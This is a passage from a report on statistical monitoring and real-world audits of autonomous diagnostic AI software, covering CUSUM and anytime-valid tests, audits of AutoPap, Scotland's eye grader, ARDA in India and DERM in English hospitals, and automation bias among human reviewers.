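No single week's flag rate is high enough to trigger a simple control chart, which usually raises an alarm when one value is more than three standard errors from normal. Here, that would take a flag rate above about 43.4 per cent. The CUSUM chart detects the smaller rise because the rise persists. With these settings, it would raise a false alarm less than once in ten years on average.

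A second chart, with μ₀ − x_t in place of x_t − μ₀, should be used to detect a fall in x_t, which is more dangerous than a rise in an autonomous service.

Real flag rates vary more than this calculation assumes. Kelly and colleagues found that rates in London differed substantially from week to week, which made drift hard to detect. An auditor can use shadow-mode data to learn how much the rate normally varies, including by season, and set k and h accordingly.

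The same formula works for misses. With 250 re-reads a week, the auditor expects 0.21 misses a week at the normal rate of one in 1,200, and 0.42 if the rate doubles. A suitable value for μ₀ + k is 0.30, between the two, so each miss adds 1 to the sum and each week subtracts 0.30. With an alarm limit of 4, the chart detects a doubling after about 26 weeks on average and raises a false alarm about once every five years.

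The single test described earlier needs 10,900 re-reads, or nearly 44 weeks. Part of the chart's advantage comes from its higher risk of a false alarm, which is about 15 per cent over 44 weeks, compared with less than 5 per cent for the single test.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of a false alarm no matter how often the auditor checks the data or when they stop. Zhou and colleagues explain these tests as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the claim that the software is good enough. If the claim is true, no betting strategy can make money on average, so a large gain is evidence against the claim.

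The imaginary programme's claimed miss rate is at most one in 1,200, and the auditor bets that it is one in 600. After each re-read, the auditor multiplies the money by the ratio of the result's probability at one in 600 to its probability at one in 1,200. A miss doubles the money. A correctly cleared case multiplies it by 0.99917, so a week of 250 re-reads without a miss reduces it by about 19 per cent.

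If the claim is true, the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, so an auditor who raises the alarm at £20 has at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole audit. If the miss rate has already doubled when the audit begins, the money takes about 40 weeks on average to reach £20.

Drift that starts later is harder to detect, because the auditor loses money while the software is working well. After a year at the normal miss rate, the auditor would typically have about 4p left. That would have to grow 500-fold to trigger an alarm, which would take about 80 weeks at the doubled rate. A CUSUM chart avoids this by never letting its sum fall below zero, as if someone topped the money up to £1 whenever it fell below that. This makes detection faster, but the chart will eventually raise a false alarm.

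Zhou and colleagues offer a compromise that divides the £1 among bets with different starting points. The bet that starts when the drift starts has no earlier losses to recover, and the lifetime limit on false alarms still holds, but each bet has a smaller stake. With 52 equal stakes, one for each week of a year, a single bet would have to grow 1,040-fold to reach £20 alone, although bets starting in nearby weeks would help.

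Their method is mainly meant to let an auditor choose cases based on earlier results. If the first few errors come from one clinic, the auditor can re-read more cases from there without invalidating the test, as long as they make each choice and bet before seeing the result. The test checks whether any sufficiently large group of cases falls below a set standard. Like any targeted review, it does not estimate average accuracy.

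One experiment audited a language model that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The model's overall agreement with human readers was 88 per cent, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learnt to concentrate on the weak categories and found the failure with fewer readings than every fixed-plan auditor except one that knew the weak categories in advance.

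In the experiments, some audits were conclusive after as few as 20 cases. An auditor using the same betting method could show in about 20 cases that a category with 58 per cent agreement falls short of an 83 per cent standard. Diagnostic misses are much rarer than the errors in those experiments, so detecting a doubled miss rate in the imaginary programme takes about 10,000 cases.

Whether a model passes an audit also depends on how well the auditor searches. In a simulation with a known failure, auditors with fixed plans often passed the faulty model because they had not searched enough where the failure was.

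### Monitoring as hypothesis testing

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal statistical tests with known error rates. They cite a review finding that only 9 per cent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

An auditor can first test whether the data have changed since before deployment. The change may be in the inputs, such as the images or the patients' ages, in how common the disease is, or in the relationship between the inputs and the disease. To compare two periods, the auditor can measure the difference between them, then shuffle the cases between the periods about 1,000 times and measure the difference again each time. If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the data have probably changed.

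The auditor next tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, τ:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

To detect drift, the auditor compares the system's current performance with its performance before deployment. The auditor assumes that performance has not fallen until the data give strong evidence that it has, then looks for the groups of patients most affected. Alternatively, the auditor can test whether performance has fallen below a fixed minimum.

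The choice of measure matters greatly when misses are rare. Dolin and colleagues use overall accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, as an example. If misses doubled in the imaginary programme, overall accuracy would fall only from 60.90 to 60.85 per cent. Sensitivity would fall from 95 to 90 per cent, but a hospital that tolerated a drop of up to 5 points (τ = 5) would still accept this.

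The first stage can also mislead because a large service will find statistically significant changes that make no difference to patients. With 100,000 patients in each of two years and a standard deviation in age of 10 years, a rise of 0.2 years in the average age would be highly significant. A test of the inputs alone also cannot detect a new disease definition. The test for a changed relationship between inputs and disease can, but both it and the performance test need correct diagnoses for comparison. A service that ran the performance test only after an input alarm would miss some declines in performance.

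Dolin and colleagues say that the performance test is particularly useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but failing to reject H₀ is weak evidence of this, as is an inconclusive comparison of two versions on a panel. To demonstrate it, the auditor would have to make an unacceptable fall in performance the null hypothesis and require evidence against it. Software would then fail if the audit had too few cases to provide that evidence.

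The proposal appears in a position paper, which gives no experimental evidence that the full procedure works in a hospital. The proposed tests assume that cases within each period are independent, which is doubtful when many come from the same clinic. Dolin and colleagues also acknowledge that gradual drift, the shortage of correct labels and finding the affected groups remain open problems.

### The cost of delay

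Patients continue to go home with undetected disease while the auditor collects evidence. At 250 a week, 10,000 re-reads take 40 weeks. If the miss rate doubled at the start, the software would miss about 77 patients in that time instead of about 38, and the auditor would find only about 17 of the 77 through re-reads.

Reading faster reduces the harm, but the service has to keep up the pace even when nothing is wrong, because it does not know when drift will start:

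| Re-reads a week | Weeks to reach 10,000 | Additional missed patients by then | Re-reads in a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 40 | 38 | 13,000 |
| 500 | 20 | 19 | 26,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 52,000 |

If most misses are among the highest-scoring tenth of cleared cases, as in the earlier example, re-reading about 1,360 cases from that group could detect a doubling of misses there. But the programme clears only about 115 such cases a week, so collecting enough would take nearly 12 weeks.

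When a change has a known date, such as the installation of a new camera, the auditor can save re-reads for the weeks that follow. Even then, the number of patients limits how fast evidence can accumulate. The imaginary programme clears about 1,154 patients a week, so an auditor who re-read all of them would need nearly nine weeks to reach 10,000.

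## Audits of diagnostic software in use

Researchers have audited software that clears cervical smears in the United States, eye photographs in Scotland and India, and skin lesions in England. Most of their figures come from before the software went into service, or from periods when a doctor still reviewed the cases it cleared. These figures are better evidence of the software's accuracy than of what happens to patients whose cases no person reviews.

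### AutoPap and cervical smears

In May 1998, twenty years before it authorised LumineticsCore, the FDA allowed a machine called AutoPap to clear cervical smears without anyone examining them. According to Beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, a copy of the FDA's approval entry, AutoPap exempts up to 25 per cent of the slides it processes successfully and selects at least 15 per cent for a second manual review. If it successfully processes 10,000 slides, the laboratory's staff read at least 7,500 and re-read at least 1,500 of those. The second review checks the staff's readings but excludes the exempted slides, so it cannot reveal disease that AutoPap missed in them.

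The approval followed a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, which used the machine as they would in routine work. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported that AutoPap was more accurate overall than existing practice, with fewer false negatives and false positives. The article gave no count of misses among the exempted slides.

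A better overall result does not show that exempting slides from human review was safe. Suppose 100 slides are abnormal and staff working alone miss 20 of them. With AutoPap, staff might miss only 10, because the second review catches some of their mistakes, but the machine might exempt another 5. Total misses would fall from 20 to 15, including 5 abnormal slides that nobody examined.

The study was also too small to establish a very low miss rate. At most about 6,250 of 25,000 slides would have been exempt. Even if experts had checked all of these and found no disease, the miss rate could still have been as high as one in 2,080 by the rule of three.

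The FDA's approval excluded slides that the laboratory had designated as high risk. The machine therefore handles a smaller share of the abnormal slides and should miss fewer of them. But the exclusion depends on the laboratory knowing which women are at high risk, and a high-risk woman's slide could go through the machine if her request form is incomplete. The approval also covered only conventionally prepared smears, so a laboratory that changed how it prepared slides could no longer rely on the approval.

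### Scotland's automated eye grader

Scotland's eye screening programme asked for a safety audit of automated grading software before adopting it. In *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, Fleming, Goatman and colleagues (2010) ran the software on 78,601 images, all already graded by people, from 33,535 consecutive patients in Glasgow and Fife.

The software first checks that a photograph is clear enough to use. It then looks for small dark dots, which may be bulges in tiny blood vessels or small bleeds, and a single dot is enough for a positive result. Its developers used only 35 images to train the part that recognises dots.

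In a disagreement audit, Fleming and colleagues found 127 patients whom the software had cleared but whom human graders had referred to a specialist, recalled after six months or sent for a closer examination because their photographs were unreadable. Seven senior ophthalmologists then graded these patients' images, mixed with 40 control images they had graded at least six months earlier. A verdict required at least five of the seven to agree.

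| Verdict on the disputed patients | Patients |
|---|---|
| The software should not have cleared the patient | 37 |
| The software was right | 63 |
| No consensus | 27 |

The ophthalmologists were fairly consistent with their own earlier grades on the control images but often disagreed with one another. All seven gave the same grade to only 20 of the 127 patients.

Fleming and colleagues report an error rate of 0.11 per cent, which is 37 missed patients divided by all 33,535 patients. But the software cleared only 12,185 patients, so the miss rate among cleared cases was one in 329. If the 27 undecided patients also count as misses, it was one in 190. If all of the roughly 160,000 people with diabetes in Scotland at the time had attended, the programme would have cleared about 58,000 a year and missed about 180.

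The software caught the most dangerous cases. It detected all 697 patients who had moderate or severe retinopathy outside the macula, the central part of the retina. Of the 37 patients it missed, 34 had disease in the macula and three had unreadable photographs. Fleming and colleagues suggest that the macular cases had fatty deposits but no obvious dots, the only sign of disease the software detects. They expected few of these patients to need laser treatment, because in another Scottish study only 13.2 per cent of patients with referable macular disease received it.

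The software also cleared 1,286 patients with mild retinopathy, about 16 per cent of those who had it. These do not count as misses, because the programme would have recalled them after 12 months anyway.

The auditors did not look for disease that the human graders had missed. In an earlier study in Grampian, which compared the software and the graders with a separate reference standard, the graders found 327 of 330 patients with disease worse than mild retinopathy. If the graders in Glasgow and Fife were equally good, they missed about 20 patients, and the software may have cleared some or all of them. At worst, the number of patients with missed disease would rise from 34 to about 54.

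The audit is much weaker evidence for small groups of patients. Fleming and colleagues found no significant difference between ethnic groups, but only 16 of the Afro-Caribbean patients needed more than routine recall. The software detected all 16, which is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 83 per cent.

### Later checks on the Scottish grader

Scotland has used the software, now called iGradingM, since 2011, or since 2012 according to WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* (2020). It clears about 40 per cent of patients. The WHO report says that the software's results are continuously checked internally and that the software is also tested on the image panel that human graders sit twice a year. The report gives no results from the internal checks or the panel.

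The panel is useful for finding gross faults, but its size limits what else it can detect. If it contains 40 patients who need referral, as the 2008 panel did, software with a sensitivity of 95 per cent would refer all 40 about one time in eight. An internal check would also need to be large, because at the miss rate from Glasgow and Fife, staff who re-read 500 cleared cases a year would expect to find only one or two misses.

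Newer software may do better than iGradingM. *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* (Fleming, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a program trained on the Scottish service's own images and grades. On images from the quality checks, the program raised fewer false alarms than either iGradingM or the human graders at the same sensitivity. In a test against the routine grades of 179,944 patients from 2006 to 2016, it would have cleared 56 per cent of screening visits, including 348 (1.5 per cent) of the 22,948 with referable disease.

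The routine grades are a doubtful reference standard for the later years. Once iGradingM was in service, the recorded grade for a patient it cleared presumably came from iGradingM, so any disease it missed would be recorded as "no disease". The comparison would then count a false alarm if the new program detected that disease and a correct result if the new program also missed it.

### Google's eye software in India

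ARDA, software from Google and its sister company Verily, has screened more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of the software after several years of use. About once a quarter, the auditors drew a random sample of roughly 400 images from all sites using ARDA. The published results cover its largest user, Aravind Eye Hospitals, from January 2019 to July 2023, with one image from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites.

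Three ophthalmologists, from a pool of 20 in the United States, graded each image and tried to settle their differences. The auditors compared their final grade with ARDA's:

| Target disease | Cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases that ARDA would not have referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or proliferative retinopathy | 146 | 97.0% | 96.4% | 0% |
| Any sight-threatening disease, including signs of swelling in the macula | 398 | 95.9% | 94.9% | 3.7% |

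ARDA graded four of the severe cases as moderate. It refers moderate cases too, so these patients would still have seen a specialist. The 3.7 per cent of sight-threatening cases that ARDA missed amounts to about 15 patients. ARDA graded 2,916 images as showing mild retinopathy or none, so it missed sight-threatening disease in roughly one in 200 of the images it cleared. A patient whose image it cleared may still have been referred because of the other eye.

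Brant and colleagues applied the audit's rates to everyone screened and estimate that ARDA has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe disease since 2019. The audit found no unreferred patients among 146 with severe disease, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 2 per cent. At that rate, the software could have failed to refer about 450 patients with severe disease over the same period.

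The results leave out images on which the ophthalmologists could not agree, which are likely to be harder for the software as well. ARDA's sensitivity of 97.0 per cent is consistent with 130 cases detected out of 134. If the ophthalmologists had failed to agree on another 10 severe cases and ARDA had graded half of them too low, including them would reduce its sensitivity to 93.8 per cent.

The accuracy figures also exclude images that were too poor to grade. ARDA rejected 20.9 per cent of the images, whereas the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1 per cent. ARDA refers anyone whose photographs it cannot grade, which is safe for patients but creates extra work for specialists. Older patients are more likely to be referred for this reason, since about a third of the images from people over 60 were ungradable, compared with 15 per cent of those from younger people.

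ARDA's results took effect without a check only in the diabetes clinics, where patients had only photographs and ARDA's grading. In the large hospitals, ophthalmologists examined every patient in full. In the vision centres, technicians examined patients and an ophthalmologist reviewed each case remotely. The main results combine all three settings, so a higher miss rate in the diabetes clinics might not show in the average.

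The auditors used the same photographs as the software. These show only the central 45 degrees of the retina, so disease nearer the edge may look milder than it is or not appear at all. The graders also had to infer macular swelling from fatty deposits, which is less reliable than using a scan that measures retinal thickness.

Employees of Google and Verily were among the authors. Random sampling and outside graders limit a developer's influence on the result, but the developer's staff still took part in the analysis and chose how to present it.

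### What a quarterly sample of 400 can show

The 4,537 images contained 146 severe cases, so a sample of 400 would contain about 13. Even if ARDA detected all 13 in one quarter, its true sensitivity could be as low as 79 per cent. If its sensitivity stayed at the normal 97 per cent, the auditors would find no more than one miss in 94 per cent of quarters. If it fell to 85 per cent, they would still find no more than one miss in about 40 per cent of quarters, so such a result would be weak evidence that sensitivity had not fallen.

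Aravind supplied only part of each quarter's sample, averaging about eight cases a quarter and 146 in total. Combining the quarters gives a reasonably precise average for four and a half years but could hide a bad period. If a three-month fault had halved ARDA's sensitivity, it would have affected about eight of the 146 cases and lowered the overall sensitivity figure by less than 3 percentage points.

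A random sample of 400 images is more useful for detecting changes that do not depend on rare disease, such as a rise in the share of images that ARDA rejects. If that share rose from 21 to 30 per cent, the sample would contain about 36 more rejections, far more than chance would usually produce. To monitor sensitivity, the auditors would need to oversample severe cases or take a much larger sample.

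### Second readings of DERM's discharges

English hospitals that began using DERM usually had a dermatologist check each case the software had marked for discharge. These checks are the main evidence on the cases that nobody would review in an autonomous service.

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reported the results from hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk. Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, funded the study and took part in its design and analysis. All six authors worked for or advised the company, and the second readers also worked with it.

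The government commissioned a separate evaluation covering 9,649 patients at four sites. According to Skin Analytics, Unity Insights and the University of Surrey carried it out. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)* summarises the findings.

| Study and period | Cases DERM marked for discharge | Discharges overturned | Cancers found among these |
|---|---|---|---|
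| Thomas and colleagues, older version, July 2021 to April 2022 | 1,561 | 583 | 12 |
| Thomas and colleagues, newer version, April to October 2022 | 1,783 | 734 | 0 |
| NIHR ARC KSS, February 2022 to April 2023 | About 2,090 | 754 | 7 |

In the government's evaluation, the seven cancers amounted to about one in every 300 cases marked for discharge, and most were low-risk basal cell carcinomas, a type that rarely spreads. Counting all 754 overturned discharges as misses would have put the miss rate at 36 per cent, but hospital dermatologists discharged 307 of those patients when they reviewed them.

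Seven is the minimum number of cancers DERM missed, because the second readers accepted the other 1,340 or so discharges and those patients had no biopsy. The readers worked from photographs and knew that DERM had classed every case as benign, so they may have overlooked some of the same cancers. They did disagree with DERM in some cases, so they were probably not simply copying its answers.

In the company's study, the second readers found 12 cancers among the 1,561 cases that the older version would have discharged, or one in 130. They found none with the newer version. This suggests that the newer version is better at detecting cancer, although by the rule of three its miss rate could still be as high as one in 594.

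The newer version was worse at detecting precancerous lesions. Thomas and colleagues also calculated the share of all lesions needing referral, including precancerous ones, that DERM classified as benign. This share rose from 6.6 per cent with the older version to 12.6 per cent with the newer one in Birmingham, and from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent in West Suffolk. But the newer version produced fewer false alarms. Whether the update made the service safer depends partly on whether the target disease includes precancerous lesions.

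### Melanomas that DERM missed

NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper prepared by the consultancy Edge Health, analysed a larger set of results, covering 33,693 lesions from April 2022 to January 2024. Of these, 835 were melanomas, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers. DERM labelled 59 of the melanomas as something else. It still flagged 19 of them as suspicious, so a dermatologist would have seen those patients, but it did not flag the other 40.

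Of those 40 melanomas, 23 came from Birmingham. The white paper could not explain why, though it notes that Birmingham receives complex referrals from other hospitals. The number is surprising because Thomas and colleagues had found no missed melanomas there with the newer version, which came into use in the month NHS England's data begin. At the later rate, their analysis of 2,585 lesions should have found about five, so chance is unlikely to explain why it found none. The patients, the software or the way the hospital recorded outcomes may have changed.

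NHS England reports a negative predictive value of 99.8 per cent for melanoma. This figure is based on all 26,944 lesions that DERM labelled as something other than melanoma, including at least 7,093 that it labelled as another cancer and sent for review. DERM therefore cleared at most 19,851 lesions, of which 40 were melanomas, a rate of at least one in 496.

The white paper proposes 99 per cent as the minimum acceptable value, based on dermatologists' results in two studies with a similar share of melanomas. Those dermatologists missed 13 melanomas in total, so the benchmark is imprecise. It is also lenient, because if 1 per cent of the 26,944 lesions had been melanomas, DERM would have mislabelled about 270 of the 835, nearly a third, and still met the standard.

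The second readers may also have missed melanomas. In a passage on additional melanomas that DERM recognised, NHS England describes 106 lesions that DERM marked as melanoma but hospital reviewers thought were benign from images. All 106 patients eventually had a biopsy. If doctors overlook melanomas that DERM detects, they probably also overlook some that it misses.

### The manufacturer's latest figures

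Skin Analytics' own surveillance covers many more patients. In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues analysed DERM's results in 31 services from December 2023 to November 2025. All the authors worked for the company or had ties to it.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity for all melanomas | 96.9% of 1,889 |
| Sensitivity for invasive melanomas | 98.1% of 1,041 |
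| Negative predictive value for melanoma | 99.9% |
| Negative predictive value for all skin cancers | 99.5% |

The 99.5 per cent matches the figure in Skin Analytics' publicity, so the publicised figure appears to be a negative predictive value. The results exceed the company's targets, which include a sensitivity of 95 per cent for melanoma. DERM could have missed 94 of the 1,889 melanomas and still met that target, and it missed about 59.

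McLauchlan and colleagues included only lesions that a dermatologist had also read. This gave them a diagnosis to compare with DERM's, but their figures do not cover patients whom DERM discharged without a human check. For lesions without a biopsy, the dermatologist's opinion was the reference standard, so a melanoma that both the dermatologist and DERM called benign counted as a correct result.

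Outcomes were missing for 26,183 (22.5 per cent) of the 116,419 lesions that DERM assessed. If one in 500 of the lesions without outcomes was a melanoma that DERM had cleared, the number of missed melanomas would nearly double.

Adding the company's figures to NHS England's could count some patients twice, because the periods overlap. An outside analysis of the same records can reveal calculation errors and misleading presentation, but it cannot supply a diagnosis that nobody made.

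### The audit method proposed for DERM

The white paper also describes how a hospital could audit DERM once second readings stop. At regular intervals, the hospital would treat a sample of lesions that DERM had classed as benign as if they were high risk. Dermatologists would review the patients with these lesions instead of discharging them, and take biopsies where necessary. This audit is stronger than re-reading photographs, because a dermatologist can examine the patient.

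NHS England gives an example with 660 lesions, from about 570 patients, and stresses that hospitals can choose other numbers. It calculated the sample size needed to detect a fall in negative predictive value from 99.8 to 99 per cent. It then simulated audits of this size, with larger falls happening at random times. The simulations gave these average times to detection, in days:

| Time between audits | Value falls to 98% | Value falls to 97% | Value falls to 96% |
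|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 109 | 48 | 45 |
| 4 months | 174 | 74 | 64 |
| 6 months | 280 | 152 | 122 |

If sensitivity fell from 99.8 to 98 per cent, the software would miss ten times as many cases. With an audit every six months, the fall would go unnoticed for more than nine months on average.

The simulated audits react slowly because they raise an alarm only when the results are strong evidence that the value is below 99 per cent. In a sample of 660 lesions, that takes at least 13 missed melanomas, compared with 1.3 expected at the normal rate. A hospital could therefore find 12, nine times the usual number, without an alarm. If the value fell to exactly 99 per cent, there would be five times as many misses as normal, but an audit would raise the alarm only about 2 per cent of the time.

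An alarm that needs ten times the normal number of misses will also rarely go off by chance, however often the hospital checks. The simulations therefore produced almost no false alarms, even with an audit every three months. NHS England's highest estimate was 0.00015 false alarms a year.

The sample size of 660 comes from a different calculation, which compares the result with DERM's normal value of 99.8 per cent. Such an audit would raise an alarm at five misses. It would detect a fall to 99 per cent about 79 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm in roughly one audit in 90. A hospital that wants early warning would do better to use this lower threshold and keep the 99 per cent standard for judging whether the service is still acceptable.

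Detecting smaller changes would require much larger samples. To detect a rise in the miss rate from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent as reliably as in the imaginary programme, the hospital would need to review about 4,500 lesions. Each lesion belongs to a patient who would otherwise have gone home, so a larger audit reduces the time the software saves. NHS England suggests auditing every four months at first and later every six months or once a year.

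### Finding out what happened to discharged patients

Cancers that both DERM and the second reader missed are discovered mainly when patients return with the same lesion. NIHR ARC KSS reports no evidence of wrongful discharges among patients who returned within six months. Thomas and colleagues also used a six-month limit, counting a cancer as missed only if the patient returned within that time.

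Six months of follow-up is probably too short. NHS England identified 24 lesions for which patients returned after a DERM assessment and discharge by a dermatologist, on average 16 months later. Eleven were cancers, including one melanoma, though some may have developed after the first visit. Seven of the 24 were biopsied both times, with a benign result at first and a suspicious one later.

A search for returning patients may also cover the wrong referral routes. According to Thomas and colleagues, about a quarter of melanomas are found through routine referrals or follow-up appointments, not urgent cancer referrals. A hospital that searched only its urgent pathway would miss patients who came back by another route, and it would not know about those who went to a different hospital. Matching all discharged patients to the national cancer registry would find many of them, though only after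 the usual delays.

The study of 8,391 patients on an autonomous skin cancer pathway, described earlier, comes closest to following people whom no dermatologist had checked. One hospital in NHS England's white paper planned to text patients six months after discharge to ask whether they still had concerns. This could reach people who would not have thought to return, but a second text after two years would be more likely to catch slow-growing cancers.

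## Whether audits can replace case-by-case review

A service that stops checking every cleared case and relies on audits instead accepts an argument with five premises:

1. The audited cases represent the cases that nobody reads.
2. The auditors can recognise the software's errors.
3. The audit finds a fault before the fault does unacceptable harm.
4. Somebody acts on the result.
5. The review that the service gives up would have caught few errors for its cost.

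All five conditions have to hold, and the last one determines how good the audit must be. Even an excellent audit is a poor substitute for clinicians who catch most of the software's misses, but patients lose little when a modest audit replaces clinicians who catch almost none.

### Whether the sample represents the other cases

A random sample of all cleared patients represents them on average, but it can miss a fault that affects few of them. If the software misreads a lesion that one patient in 5,000 has, an audit of 600 cases will probably contain no such patient. The auditor can sample a rare group more heavily, but only if somebody has thought of the group and the records identify it.

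An audit's sample cannot represent next month's patients. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement for five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) tell hospitals to expect even an unchanged model to get worse as equipment and patients change. A good audit result therefore supports autonomous use only under the conditions its cases came from. Case-by-case review has an advantage here, because a clinician who reads every image doesn't have to assume that any of them is typical.

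### Whether the auditors can recognise the errors

Auditors may overlook the same lesions as the software, especially if they trained in the same way as the people who labelled its images. This limits what an audit can prove, but it is a weak argument for keeping case-by-case review, because the reviewing clinician would have the same training and look at the same image.

An audit can even do better than case-by-case review, because checking fewer patients allows it to gather better evidence on each one. No service could examine all 60,000 cleared patients in person, but it could call back 600, as NHS England proposes for skin lesions. Those examinations might reveal a type of error that reviewing all 60,000 patients' photographs would miss.

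### Whether the audit finds faults in time

Brady and colleagues point out that monitoring after the fact lets a model keep giving wrong results until there is enough data to confirm the problem. In the imaginary programme, confirming that misses had doubled took about 40 weeks at 250 re-reads a week.

They suggest getting faster warnings by checking whether each new image resembles the training data and by running a second model alongside the first. Like a change in the flag rate, these warnings can appear the same day but do not prove that accuracy has fallen.

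The service has to decide in advance how many additional missed patients it would tolerate, because statistics cannot determine how much harm is unacceptable. It then has to choose a sample large enough to keep within that number. Case-by-case review can also be slow to reveal a fault, because clinicians may correct it in one patient after another for months without anyone noticing the pattern, unless somebody counts the corrections.

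### Whether somebody acts on the result

In Peru, most of the tuberculosis laboratories with poor results did not improve, apparently because the audit brought them no more staff. Autonomous software creates a similar staffing problem. If the imaginary programme switched its software off, clinicians would have another 1,154 images to read every week. An audit of 250 cases a week keeps enough readers in practice for only about a fifth of that work. A hospital that no longer employs the other readers it would need will be tempted to find excuses for a bad audit result.

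A hospital can prepare for this, for example by agreeing to share readers with neighbouring hospitals. Brady and colleagues also want staff to have a simple way to disable autonomous software. But keeping readers in reserve costs money, which reduces the savings that made autonomous use attractive.

### What reviewers miss when they see the software's answer

Automation bias is the tendency of reviewers to accept a machine's answer. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in 27 radiologists, who each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

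| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because no real product was involved. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than good software is, which might have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be in a service where one in 1,200 cleared cases is a miss.

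In a more recent experiment, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues compared unaided reading with reading assisted by a commercial product. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first worked alone, then used the software six weeks later. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the 60 test cases included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median reader found 71 per cent of these when working alone, but only 39 per cent with the software.

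Eye tracking showed that the readers also searched these images slightly less, with 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. This change is small compared with the fall in cancers found, so less searching may not fully explain that fall. With only ten readers and 14 missed cancers, the exact size of the fall in detection is uncertain.

The software's false alarms did less harm. On the 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21 per cent without it to 39 per cent with it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm alone, but only two did with the software, even though it had marked three spots. The marks had low scores, of 10 and 35 per cent, which may have reassured the readers.

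False alarms can mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans. When the software raised a false alarm, the share of these scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63 per cent.

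Experience did not protect the British mammography readers from the software's misses in the same way, possibly because an expert can examine and dismiss the spot flagged by a false alarm but has no such spot to check after a miss. Reviewers of cases the software has cleared need to find these misses.

### How many errors review still catches

The British readers found more than a third of the cancers the software had missed, even though they could see its answer. In a Milan study summarised by AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists resisted deliberately wrong advice in about two-thirds of cases.

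Evidence from working services also shows that review catches errors. Second readers in English hospitals found 12 cancers among 1,561 cases that an older version of DERM would have discharged. NICE's external assessors estimate that a professional's review could raise sensitivity for skin cancer from 95 per cent to about 98. Reviewers would then catch about three in every five cancers that DERM misses.

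At that rate, clinicians who reviewed every cleared case in the imaginary programme would find 30 of its 50 missed patients each year. The British readers took a median of 25 seconds to read an unmarked mammogram. At that speed, 60,000 readings would take about 417 hours, or about 14 hours for each missed patient found. Real reviews take longer because the reader has to open the case and record a result, but many services would still consider them worthwhile.

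The larger drawback of case-by-case review may be that it refers healthy patients unnecessarily. If reviewers wrongly flagged 2 per cent of healthy patients, they would refer about 1,200 of them to find 30 people with the disease. Skin cancer reviewers overturned more than a third of DERM's proposed discharges, so the clinic had to do much of the work that the software had saved.

Review catches few errors per thousand readings because good software makes few, but it may still catch a large share of them. The premise that review catches few errors for the effort it takes is therefore doubtful in general. The case for dropping review is strongest where reviewers only confirm the software's answer, or where they refer so many healthy patients that others have to wait.

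A hospital can also improve the review instead of abandoning it. If clinicians record their own reading before they see the software's result, they cannot copy it. In the British experiment, unaided readers found almost twice as many of the cancers the software missed as aided readers did.

### How software differs from the readers these audits were built for

A tired technician may miss an obvious clump of bacilli on one slide and then find a single faint bacillus on the next. Such lapses are scattered, so a second person usually catches them. Software doesn't tire and reads every image the same way, but its errors cluster in particular kinds of case, such as the retinas with fatty deposits but no dark dots that Scotland's grader cleared. Running the software again on the same image won't catch the error, and a patient with that kind of disease may receive the wrong result every year.

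A fault in a model also appears at every site that uses the same version, so bad training endangers patients at all of them rather than at one laboratory, as it would with a technician. But an error found at one site is a warning to every other site, which is seldom true of a technician's error.

Laboratory audits also improve the people they check. Technicians can learn from the slides they misread, and the prospect of a recheck gives them a reason to take care. An audit has neither effect on software. Brady and colleagues wrote in 2024 that every approved radiology tool was static, so a hospital could not retrain one on its own cases. The same misses will continue until the maker releases a new version or the hospital changes the threshold. A correction can reach every site at once, but so can any new fault it introduces.

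### Fifty readers and one model

Suppose the imaginary programme's 60,000 cleared patients attend 50 sites of equal size. In one version, each site has its own human reader. Each year, every reader has a one in ten chance of having a bad habit, independently of the others. A reader with the habit misses 10 patients that year, and one without it misses nobody. On average, 5 readers have the habit each year, so the programme misses 50 patients.

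In the other version, one model reads for all 50 sites. Each year it has a one in ten chance of a fault that makes it miss 10 patients at every site. It misses 500 patients in a faulty year and none in other years, so it also averages 50 a year.

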